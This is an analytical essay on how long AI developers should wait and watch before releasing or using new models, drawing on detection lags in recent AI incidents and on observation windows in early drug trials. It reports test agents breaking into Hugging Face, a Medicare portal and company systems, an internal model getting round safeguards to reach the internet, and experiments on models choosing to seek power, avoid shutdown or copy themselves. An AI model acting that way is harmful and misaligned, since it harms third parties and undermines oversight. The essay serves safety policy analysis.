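The true average is probably longer than 35 days, because the list includes only incidents that somebody has found. If an agent broke into a system in May and nobody has noticed yet, the lag is already more than six months but isn't counted. Luck also shortened at least one of the lags. OpenAI found the Medicare activity because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review earlier runs. If the agents had chosen a less alert victim in July, the Medicare case might have stayed hidden well into the autumn.

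All the 2026 incidents arose in testing, so they don't directly show how fast problems surface when the public is using a model. Problems might surface more slowly in public use, since testers control their own runs and can search the records afterwards. But OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, which suggests the opposite. Both may be true of different harms, since a break-in leaves traces that an automatic monitor can recognise, whereas a criminal who gets useful advice from a chatbot may leave nothing unusual behind.

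The formula also treats each discovery as independent, but these incidents surfaced in a cluster because one investigation at Irregular exposed cases at four companies. A record can therefore look clean for months and then change within weeks. On 1 July 2026 nobody had reported any of the intrusions in the table, although Gemini had already entered three companies' systems and OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal.

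### What else spoils the count

The formula assumes that someone eventually finds and reports every harmful event. If only half are ever reported, the share noticed after 49 days drops from 32% to 16%, and the bound grows by a factor of 6.3 instead of 3.2.

Companies have some discretion over what they report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its three cases because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google disclosed them only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Its reasoning is understandable, since the model stopped by itself in all three cases. But anyone estimating how often models enter systems without permission needs to know about harmless cases too.

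OpenAI's reporting rules can also delay disclosure of a case. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the announcement didn't appear to mention the Medicare case, which OpenAI had known about for a month. For security reasons, OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track". There is a good argument for giving a victim time to repair its systems before the weakness becomes public, but the delay means that cases with outside victims enter the count last.

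Even a determined search may not produce a final count of incidents. Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident, which either escaped its review of 141,000 runs or happened outside them. Sometimes people see an event but can't tell who caused it. KTVU lists attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found these consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently assign responsibility.

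A model can also change after release, which makes its earlier harmless uses weaker evidence about later ones. Besides the raised usage limit described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues mention connections to outside tools, new agent frameworks, and software that automatically searches for more effective prompts. Such improvements can arrive long after release, when many other products already depend on the model, and they can spread quickly compared with the months it takes to develop a new model. Suppose a model has completed 100 million harmless conversations and then gains the ability to operate a computer. After its first 1,000 harmless sessions of computer use, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that kind of use is three in 1,000, and the earlier conversations do little to lower it.

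People who intend serious harm may also time their attempts. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures, including staged deployment, the gradual widening of access that Shevlane and colleagues recommended. Some of the experts pointed out that bad actors could wait for full release before attempting anything serious. If they did, an early stage without incidents would show only how the model behaves with cooperative users.

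A newer model usually arrives before the record of the old one's harms is complete. With a 60-day lag and a new release every 49 days, people will have noticed 32% of the harmful events from the first model's 49 days of use when its successor comes out. If they keep investigating that period, they will have found 70% by day 98, when the next successor is due, and 92% by day 180. Much of the evidence about a model therefore arrives in time to influence the release after next.

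That evidence is still useful if the newer models share the fault. But users who have moved on stop generating evidence about the old model, and slow harms that depend on months of habitual use may never develop far enough for anyone to recognise them. Designers of early drug trials handle such incomplete records by giving participants less weight until their observation period ends.

### What can shorten the wait

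The share of events noticed depends on the ratio of T to m, so a developer can raise it by waiting longer or by finding problems faster. If monitoring cut the average lag from 60 days to two, people would have noticed 86% of events after two weeks, which is more than they would notice in 180 days with a 60-day lag.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced plans to improve monitoring and alerts inside its research systems, including automatic checks on the models' written reasoning. The July tests had run with certain safeguards off. Turning safeguards off removes protection just when a model is making its strongest attempts to break into something, so such tests need better monitoring than usual.

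Monitoring has its own limits. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers may collect more data than they can handle, that they must trade false alarms against missed events, and that skilled attackers or the models themselves may evade the monitors. At a billion conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, and somebody would have to find the few real cases among them. A developer also sees only what happens on its own service, so it can read a request for chemistry advice but can't see what the user does with the answer months later.

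Sharing reports between companies can shorten the lag for everyone, as Irregular's notices did for four developers at once. Of the measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, experts most consistently considered this one effective. Between 70% and 91%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that sharing safety incidents and security information would effectively reduce it. Several also wanted reports to be prompt and to include near misses, which would have covered Google's three cases.

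Another approach is to let more people use the model early, which raises n before the main release. Experts in the survey saw staged deployment as a way to observe real-world effects on a small scale, catch unforeseen risks and gain time to adapt safeguards. Others doubted that it would reveal risks that emerge only at larger scale or among more diverse users, and at least one feared that a trial could give false assurance if it missed something major.

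Suppose a fault will seriously harm one user in 100,000. An early-access group of 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including a victim. If the trial goes well and the company then opens the model to 300 million people, about 3,000 of them will suffer the harm. Expanding gradually would limit the harm. If each stage involves ten times as much use as the one before, and one stage passes without harm, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of harmful events in the next is at most about 30. That figure assumes immediate detection. With two-week stages and a 60-day lag in detection, it rises to about 280, so gradual release protects people only if the stages are long compared with the time it takes to notice harm.

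The survey is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed it, and fewer than 8% of respondents worked in industry. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised those companies. The written comments on staged deployment appear only as summaries, with no count of how many experts held each view.

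Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast rare faults from a small test instead of waiting for many users to find them. An ordinary safety test puts each question to a model once and records whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A question that a model refuses 99 times may still get a dangerous answer on the hundredth attempt, so even a test with no failures contains information about risk.

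Much of that risk comes from the few most effective questions. The more questions people ask, the more effective the best of them is likely to be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. The researchers found that each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to explain why this pattern should be common. They estimate the factor from the ten highest probabilities in a small test and then extrapolate to larger n.

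Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most effective question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the most effective in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts. In natural logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 questions, multiply it by 0.75 twice more, which gives 3.89. The most effective of 100,000 questions will therefore probably produce a harmful answer about one time in 50, which is 20 times the highest rate in the test of 1,000.

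The researchers tried this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000. An estimate that is too low gives a developer false confidence. This happened in 34% of cases with their method, compared with 72% with a simpler statistical method.

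They also asked whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere when given different instructions about its role. The forecasts missed the true probability by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions a developer would most need to forecast, where no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a bad option in a test may not act the same way in real work.

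A tenfold error is tolerable if the forecast is far from the danger level, but too large to settle a close decision. The method has also not been tested under conditions as demanding as a real release. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many questions as the test, so a developer would have to test a million questions to forecast for a billion at the same ratio. The researchers think their method would extend further, but they couldn't check this because generating the true answer at that scale was too expensive.

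More seriously, the experiments drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, whereas real users find new applications and attackers change their approach when one fails. The researchers suggest running the forecasts continuously during deployment, based on what users are currently asking. Some waiting would still be necessary, but a developer might see the risk rising before the first harmful answer. The method can't help with a harm that nobody has defined in advance.

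*PosteriorBench* (2026), a set of tests published in November, evaluates ways to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that researchers can study it before deployment. None of the earlier training methods it examined did better than a simple baseline, which is to generate transcripts until the behaviour turns up and then train the model on those examples. The rarer the behaviour, the more transcripts the baseline needs. If something happens once in a million transcripts, collecting 100 genuine examples takes about 100 million of them.

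## How do early drug trials decide how long to watch before raising the dose?

New drugs usually reach people first in a phase I trial, a small study to find out which doses people can tolerate. Investigators give a low dose to one group, called a cohort, and watch them before giving a higher dose to the next. Like an AI developer between two models, investigators learn more by waiting but delay everything that follows. The observation window is how long they watch a participant before the result counts towards the next dose decision. Two accidents have shaped European thinking about how long that window should be.

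### London and Rennes

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, report that staff began the infusions at 8 a.m. and started a new one every ten minutes. The earliest symptom, a severe headache, came 50 minutes after an infusion, so the investigators had no warning before 8.50, when the sixth of the eight infusions was due. All six men given the drug went into intensive care with failing organs, and all six survived.

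Every man who received the drug showed signs of a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes of his dose. If the staff had waited two hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) notes that the trial's investigators had to watch each cohort for at least 14 days before raising the dose. But they left only ten minutes between one volunteer and the next, where a longer wait was needed. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute interval, and an immunologist had advised that the kind of reaction that followed was unlikely. The starting dose also looked very cautious, at a five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys, but later laboratory work suggested that it was close to the most stimulating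 dose a human could receive.

In Rennes in January 2016, the harm took longer to appear. Healthy volunteers were taking repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, which blocks the enzyme FAAH. One of them fell ill on 10 January, and the clinic gave the others in his group another dose the next morning. He died a week after entering hospital, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Five others needed hospital treatment, and at least two had serious neurological damage.

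Other drugs that block FAAH had already been through several human trials, a British regulator told *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. That record was less reassuring than it seemed, because a committee set up by the French medicines agency concluded that the harm involved more than blocking the enzyme, according to ANSM's *FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016). In its final report, the committee blamed the drug's poor selectivity, repeated doses far above what was needed to block the enzyme completely, and a probable build-up in the brain, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes, l'ANSM confirme la toxicité inexpliquée de la molécule*.

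A two-hour pause after the first dose would therefore have revealed nothing in the Rennes trial. The trial needed a longer wait between starting the first volunteer and starting the others, and a rule to stop everyone's doses as soon as he fell ill.

### What sets the interval

The Royal Statistical Society's working party called for a "proper interval" between dosing one participant and the next, long enough for problems to emerge. Investigators can estimate this interval from how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug, and from when its effects should be strongest. The working party recommended waiting at least until the drug's concentration or effect was expected to peak, and suggested that early in a trial it might be safer to wait until the concentration had fallen back to a low level. For example, if a drug peaks after three hours and has largely gone after 30 hours, investigators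 would wait at least three hours, or 30 to be more cautious. An industry task force had recommended at least 24 hours between cohorts, but the working party objected that nobody had explained the choice of 24 hours.

Good trial design can shorten the total wait. Suppose a trial needs six people on the drug and six on placebo at each dose, and the proper interval between dosings is one day. Treating all 12 people one at a time takes 11 days of waiting. Treating them in pairs, with one person in each pair on the drug, takes five and still gives the drug to only one person at a time. A small disadvantage of pairs is that staff can more easily guess who received the drug.

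The European Medicines Agency issued its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* in first-in-human trials in 2007, after the London accident, and revised it after Rennes. The guideline recommends sentinel dosing, in which one person in each cohort receives the drug before the others. Someone on placebo may start at the same time. Investigators then watch for an "adequate period" and review the results before treating the rest of the cohort. The guideline gives no standard number of hours or days. The length depends on how the drug moves through the body, what it does there, and how uncertain the investigators are about it.

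Investigators must review safety data from each cohort before anyone gets the next dose. The trial's written plan has to state the time between cohorts in advance. Investigators may be able to extend the review if new findings call for it, but to shorten it they need a substantial amendment, a formal change that the authorities must approve. Such a trial has both a minimum wait and an evidence gate, and schedule pressure can't easily weaken either.

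The guideline also covers harm that appears after the decision to raise the dose. Each review covers all the earlier cohorts, so if the plan requires 48 hours of safety data and something significant happens on day seven, the next review can still take it into account. In healthy volunteers, one serious adverse reaction should be enough to stop dosing. That rule addresses what happened in Rennes, but applying it still requires judgement, because an illness counts as a reaction only if the drug at least possibly caused it.

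### Side effects after the window closes

Cancer trials usually enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers and accept harsher side effects because the disease is so dangerous. Investigators look for dose-limiting toxicities, side effects severe enough to stop them from raising the dose further. Traditionally they count only those that appear in the first cycle of treatment, which often lasts three or four weeks. This custom dates from conventional chemotherapy, but many newer drugs target particular molecules in cancer cells, and patients take them continuously for months.

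Postel-Vinay and colleagues examined the records of 445 patients in 36 trials at two cancer hospitals to check how many serious side effects this window misses (*Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents*, 2011). The patients had 57 severe or life-threatening side effects, 24 during the first cycle and 33 afterwards. More than half therefore came too late to influence a traditional decision on dose.

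The first cycle was still the most dangerous one on average. The 445 patients went through 1,566 cycles, of which 1,121 came after the first. There were about 5.4 severe effects per 100 first cycles and 2.9 per 100 later ones. The later cycles produced more severe effects in total because there were so many more of them. After the sixth cycle the risk almost disappeared.

Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues found a similar result in a larger study, *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (2014), which covered 2,084 patients from 54 trials. They counted 936 severe side effects in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five, so 54% occurred after the observation window had closed. For 18.6% of patients, the first severe effect came after the first cycle, so they would have been counted as tolerating the drug when the dose was decided.

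Late side effects may not be limited to the newer drugs. In *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials of molecularly targeted and cytotoxic agents*, Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018) studied 127 patients in 15 trials at one British centre. Among patients who had severe side effects, the first one came after the first cycle for 60% of those on targeted drugs and 58% of those on combinations that included conventional chemotherapy. The sample is small, but it suggests that the traditional window always missed more than its users assumed.

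Waiting six cycles at every dose would catch nearly all of these effects. But with four-week cycles and five dose levels, the trial would take more than two years, even if all the patients in each cohort started treatment on the same day. Dying patients would wait longer for a drug that might help them, so statisticians looked for a way to use incomplete observations.

### Counting people whose window is still open

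Cheung and Chappell proposed the best-known solution, the time-to-event continual reassessment method, in *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000). It builds on an earlier method in which investigators draw a curve linking each dose to its risk, update the curve after each result, and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a chosen target, such as 25%. The earlier method required complete results from everyone enrolled so far, but Cheung and Chappell's gives partial weight to patients still under observation.

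If the window is T days long, someone who has gone u days without a severe effect counts with weight u/T. This weight makes sense if a severe effect is equally likely on any day of the window. If p is the chance of a severe effect over the whole window, the chance of one by day u is p × u/T, and the chance of none by then is 1 − p × u/T. Anyone who has already had a severe effect counts in full, because further waiting can't change that result.

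Here is an example with three people on the same dose and a window of 84 days.

| Participant | Observed so far | Weight | Contribution to the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 days, no severe effect | 1 | 1 − p |
| B | 42 days, no severe effect | 0.5 | 1 − p/2 |
| C | Severe effect on day 21 | 1 | p |

Multiplying the contributions gives p(1 − p)(1 − p/2), which is greatest when p is about 0.42, so the best estimate of the risk is 42%. If the investigators had ignored B because her window was still open, they would have seen one severe effect in two people and estimated 50%. If they had counted her as safe, they would have estimated 33%. Counting unfinished participants as safe understates the risk, while ignoring them overstates it because bad results arrive early and good ones only at the end of the window.

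The estimate then changes as B is followed for longer. It falls to 33% if she reaches day 84 without a severe effect and rises to 67% if she has one before then. A real trial's calculation uses results from people on every dose. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* explains that the weight multiplies the risk given by the whole curve, so a bad result at one dose also raises the estimates for the others.

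This method can save a lot of time. A pancreatic cancer trial that used it took 75 weeks. Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the trial in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* and calculated that waiting for complete results from the same number of patients would have taken 162 weeks.

The weights are reliable only if the trial is right about when severe effects tend to occur. Yin and colleagues reviewed 61 trials of this kind, of which 33 assumed that severe effects were equally likely throughout the window. Others expected them to come early. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial with a 52-week window that gave patients 60% of full weight after eight weeks. If the trial had assumed that severe effects were equally likely throughout,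 it would have given them 15%. The higher figure is reasonable if most of the harm appears in the first two months, but dangerously optimistic otherwise. Such assumptions are often impossible to check, because 35 of the 61 trials didn't report when their severe effects occurred.

Fast enrolment increases the error caused by a wrong assumption about when harm appears. Suppose a drug's severe effects never appear before week ten of a 12-week window, and the trial enrols one person a week. After nine weeks, nine people have been followed for between one and nine weeks without harm. Each is weighted by the fraction of the window completed, and the weights add up to 45/12, or 3.75, so together they count as nearly four people who finished the window safely. Yet none of them has reached the dangerous period. If the trial enrols three people a week, the total weight rises to 11.25 and the dose looks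 safer, although the investigators know nothing more about late effects. By then, they may also have moved some of the 27 participants to higher doses.

*Practical modifications to the time-to-event continual reassessment method* warns that fast enrolment combined with late effects leads investigators to raise doses too aggressively. One remedy, proposed in *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials*, is to suspend enrolment temporarily when the predicted risk to the next patients is too high.

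Another approach is to require some people to complete a minimum period. In the pancreatic trial, two patients had to finish at least nine weeks on a dose before anyone received a higher one. Yet the fifth patient received a higher dose when only one had finished nine weeks. The published paper gives no reason, but Yin and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have accepted 18 weeks of observation in total instead. Watching six people for three weeks each would also meet that total, but it wouldn't show what happens in week nine.

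The rolling six is a simpler method that uses no statistical model. In the traditional design, investigators treat three people at a dose, then stop enrolling until all three have finished the observation window. The rolling six lets them enrol up to six while earlier results are pending, and they raise the dose only when enough results are in. Skolnik and colleagues proposed it for children's cancer trials and simulated 1,000 trials with a new patient every ten days on average. The rolling six took 294 days and the traditional design 350, with almost the same number of dose-limiting toxicities.

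The rolling six design shortens the wait between patients but does little about late effects. Of the 76 rolling six trials that Yin and colleagues found, only five watched for dose-limiting toxicities beyond the first cycle. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2011) argue in *The Superiority of the Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method to the Rolling Six Design* that the time-to-event weighting method works better for children's trials.

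### How far the comparison carries over to AI

For an AI developer, a scaling step is like a higher dose, the interval between models is like the observation window, and a serious incident is like a dose-limiting toxicity. The first customers in a staged release are like the sentinels. An important difference is that each trial participant's window starts with their own first dose, whereas the interval between two models ends on the same day for everyone. Someone who starts using a model on day 40 of a 49-day interval has been observed for only nine days when the next model arrives.

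AI developers can observe far more people than early drug trials can, which helps greatly with rare effects but much less with slow ones. Suppose that some users gradually come to depend on a chatbot in a way that damages their lives, and that this can take up to 180 days. After 49 days, even users who started on the first day have a weight of 49/180, or 0.27. A million of them without a known case would count as about 272,000 people observed for the full 180 days. By the rule of three, that excludes a risk above roughly one in 90,000.

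But this holds only if the harm is equally likely to appear on any of the 180 days. If it never appears before day 60 and no user has reached that day, the million users provide no evidence against it, and neither would a hundred million. The popular AI product is then like the drug trial that enrolled too fast, because many people have used it without apparent harm but none have used it long enough for the harm to appear.

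It is also harder to identify the cause of slow harms. In London, all six men on the drug fell ill and neither of the two on placebo did. Chance alone would produce that pattern once in 28 times, which is weak evidence by itself, yet nobody doubted that the drug was responsible. As the Royal Statistical Society pointed out, healthy people on placebo almost never react like that, and the timing fitted. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network is similarly easy to recognise as a problem. But loneliness and poor concentration are common without AI, so researchers need a comparison group to detect a moderate increase. A company that gives a new model to all its users at once loses the most convenient comparison group, which is users who don't have the model yet.

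The European guideline lets a volunteer join a higher-dose cohort only after a washout period, in which the earlier dose leaves the body. But AI companies replace models quickly, and users often switch to the new model on the day it comes out, which effectively ends observation of the old one. If a user comes to harm two months later, investigators may struggle to tell which model contributed.

The greatest weakness of the comparison between drug trials and AI releases is that trial windows rest on pharmacology. The level of a drug in the body peaks and then falls, so investigators can often predict when the danger from one dose will have mostly passed. An AI model has no half-life, and new tools can make it more dangerous months after release. No known property of the model itself determines whether the wait should be 14, 60 or 90 days.

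Predictions from pharmacology can also be wrong, as both accidents showed. In London, investigators had misjudged the safe dose from tests on monkeys, and in Rennes, the drug caused harm beyond its intended effect. Several of the precautions that followed don't depend on knowing how a drug works. Investigators expose one person before many, include late results from earlier doses in every review, stop after a single serious reaction, and cannot shorten the wait on their own authority. AI developers could adopt all of these precautions, but they would still need some other basis for choosing the number of days to wait.

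Cancer researchers found part of their basis for choosing a window by counting when side effects appeared. The larger study by Postel-Vinay and colleagues recorded whether more than 2,000 severe side effects came before or after the end of the first cycle. For AI, the recent incidents with public dates provide four known detection lags, meaning the time between when a harm began and when somebody noticed it. A shared record of these lags would let developers choose a window from experience, at least for familiar types of harm.

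Holding back the next step is also easier in a drug trial. The higher dose is usually more of the same substance, which can be stored while investigators watch the current cohort. A new AI model may take months to train, so companies work on it in parallel. The guideline permits some parallel work in trials. For example, investigators may separately study how food affects the drug while they test rising single doses, provided the exposure is no higher than a level they have already reviewed. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to continue research with an existing model while holding back the new one, as Gould and Bostock expect companies to do.

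Training fits that exception less well, because it produces a model more capable than any the company has reviewed. One could argue that nobody has received the higher dose while the new model remains isolated, but not once it can act on the outside world during training or testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during that stage, before the most capable of them had been released.

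## What does a fixed wait achieve?

The people who proposed fixed waits for AI had no measured quantity, such as a half-life, to calculate them from, and their proposals range from ten days to nine months. The waits also start at different events and delay different steps. The table lists the main waits and proposals since 2019.

| Wait | What starts the clock | What has to wait | Who can extend it |
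|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019: nine months, in stages | Release of the previous size | Public release of the next size | OpenAI |
| Open letter, March 2023: at least six months | The date of the letter | Training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 | Developers, or governments through a moratorium |
| Rolling thresholds, 2025: one shared cycle | A date common to all developers | The next round of training | The regulator |
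| US executive order, June 2026: up to 30 days | Government access to the model | Public release | 30 days is the upper limit |
| Anthropic, November 2026: 14 days | End of training | The model's use in capability research | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law: 60 to 90 days | End of training | The same, at every frontier company | A government agency |
| annawang's proposal: 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | Filing of the model's hash with an auditor | All internal use except safety testing | A legislature |
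| Anthropic, November 2026: at least six weeks | The original start date in November | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic |

### Holding back the release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of plausible text. It withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a version with 124 million weights straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-weight model in November. Outsiders had two and a half to four months with each version before the next arrived. OpenAI hadn't fixed those gaps in advance. It had only promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, and the August release came within a week of that date.

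The stages produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four sizes. The average score out of ten was 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model, so the last increase in size made the text only slightly more convincing. OpenAI also said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, however, two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own model of the size that OpenAI was withholding, which shows that a developer waiting alone can hold back a danger only until somebody else reproduces it.

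OpenAI had trained all four sizes before the first announcement, so the staged release slowed public access but not the company's own research. Later release delays work the same way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer holds before release as slowing AI, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. For example, according to techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from February to June. But Anthropic's staff had used the model widely even before its development ended.

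The American executive order of June 2026 gives the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, which would just satisfy the European code of practice. But the order's 30 days is a maximum, whereas a waiting rule sets a minimum. Unless something else guarantees a minimum, a company could give the government its model only two days before launch.

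### Holding back the training run

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted companies and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly.

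No leading developer stopped. The pause probably wouldn't have slowed the leader much either, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. It would mainly have held back rivals trying to catch up with GPT-4. The six months were to start with the letter, regardless of how long anyone had studied any particular model. The signatories also didn't say what should happen if the six months ended without the protocols.

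*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* (2025) proposes a recurring fixed wait, in which all frontier companies would follow one schedule of training, evaluation and approval. A company that ignored the schedule would lose access to the market. On a shared schedule, no company gains by cutting its own evaluation short, but evaluators receive all the models at the same time. In the earlier example of seven companies that each release a model every 49 days, evaluators receive one model a week. Under the proposal they would receive seven at once and then none for seven weeks, so the same staff would have less time for each model unless the evaluation period was long.

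Anthropic's six-week delay is much more modest. The company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then, The Straits Times reported. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in September came after an internal model got round safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

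Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company can get this benefit from waiting without observing a model. But the figure is hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate trivial flaws from serious ones and Anthropic would presumably have fixed some of them without a delay.

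### Holding back the model's help

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to the use of a finished model. Safety work may continue during the wait, but the public has no access to the model, so any evidence comes from internal study. The wait also includes only ten working days, half the European code's minimum.

Two weeks of study could still prevent some harm. If a model tends to insert weaknesses into code, the danger that Charnock and colleagues described, it is much better to find out before the model starts writing code for its successor. Recent incidents give a rough idea of what two weeks would catch. The detection lag is known for three incidents from testing, and only the Hugging Face attack was detected in less than 14 days. A 60-day wait would have covered the Medicare case with two days to spare and might have covered Google's. A 90-day wait would have covered all three.

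Amodei wants the law to impose a wait in the same range, 60 to 90 days, on a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". A qualified government agency would be able to increase the wait substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

The word "significantly" matters because each new model is now only a small improvement on the last. At the pace of early 2026, a typical new model scored about 1.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the one before. If a regulator defined a significant increase as five points and compared each model with its predecessor, no model would ever have to wait, even though the frontier would rise by 14 points a year. annawang's proposal avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. Every third model would then have to wait, since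 three typical increases add up to 5.7 points.

annawang's wait is also broader than Anthropic's in what it forbids. A new model could do nothing inside the company except undergo safety testing, so employees couldn't use it for sales reports or customer support either. The developer could continue to train the model during the wait, but each new checkpoint would need its own hash and its own count of days. If a company fixed a fault on day nine of ten, the corrected model would start again from day one. For emergencies, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

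The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear. annawang's examples are models that work in large groups, carry out long tasks or remember earlier sessions. Faster tests can't do much to shorten the wait, because finding out how an agent behaves in the third week of a project means running it for three weeks.

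### The case for a clock

A fixed wait is easy to understand and to write into a law. Anyone can check whether the wait is over, whereas experts disagree about what would count as proof that a model is safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the science of risk assessment is so immature that any decision to block a model will involve a contested judgement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has promoted waiting periods. A fixed wait involves fewer contested judgements, although somebody still has to decide which models and which kinds of work it covers.

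A fixed wait also shifts the burden of argument inside a company. Without one, a tester who wants another week has to show managers that something is wrong, which is difficult before the tests are finished. A 60-day rule gives the tester that week without anyone having to justify it. This protection depends on who can shorten the wait. In a European drug trial, investigators need the authorities' approval to shorten the time between doses. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, which it can end whenever it likes.

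Outsiders can check a wait only if they can see when it starts and ends. That was easy with GPT-2, because anyone could download each version on the day it came out. Anthropic's two measures are much harder to check. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day pretraining begins.

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives some independent reason to believe that the delay happened. In that document, filed on 26 October, the company already told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus doesn't show whether six weeks is the right figure.

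The 14-day wait has no such backing, and it is harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the work. A researcher might use a new model in its first week to build difficult tests for dangerous behaviour, which is safety work. But if a colleague later trains the next model on those tests, the new model has helped to build its successor. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is ambiguous from the start, because it makes the model both safer and more useful. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety work, but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of what the model did during them.

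annawang's hash would fix the starting date, but it wouldn't prove that employees left the model alone afterwards. For that, an auditor would need records of the computing jobs that ran the model, and enough access to see what the jobs were for. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, so such access is possible. It has limits, however. thezvi observes that AI companies haven't given their embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Research on the next model is exactly where those secrets are.

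Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he presents the 14-day wait as a step towards a law. That law would need to provide for an inspector as well as set the length of the wait.

### How much time a wait buys

The direct effect of a wait before a new model may be used for research is that researchers must use an older one in the meantime. Suppose a company finishes training a model every 49 days, about as often as OpenAI released one in early 2026. With a 14-day wait, its researchers must use the previous model for 14 of every 49 days, or 29% of the time. With a 60-day wait, they can never use the newest model for research, because its successor is finished before the wait ends. At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, models improve by about half a point in 14 days and 2.3 points in 60 days.

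Those are small handicaps, but they recur with every model, and each slowdown also delays the models that would have sped up later research. Gould and Bostock estimated the total effect using the AI Futures Project's model of an AI takeoff, a period in which AI research accelerates as AI does more of it. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. A central assumption is that research continues with the best model already in use. Lifland gives estimates from the same organisation's modelling for two earlier milestones and for Anthropic's training delay.

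| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
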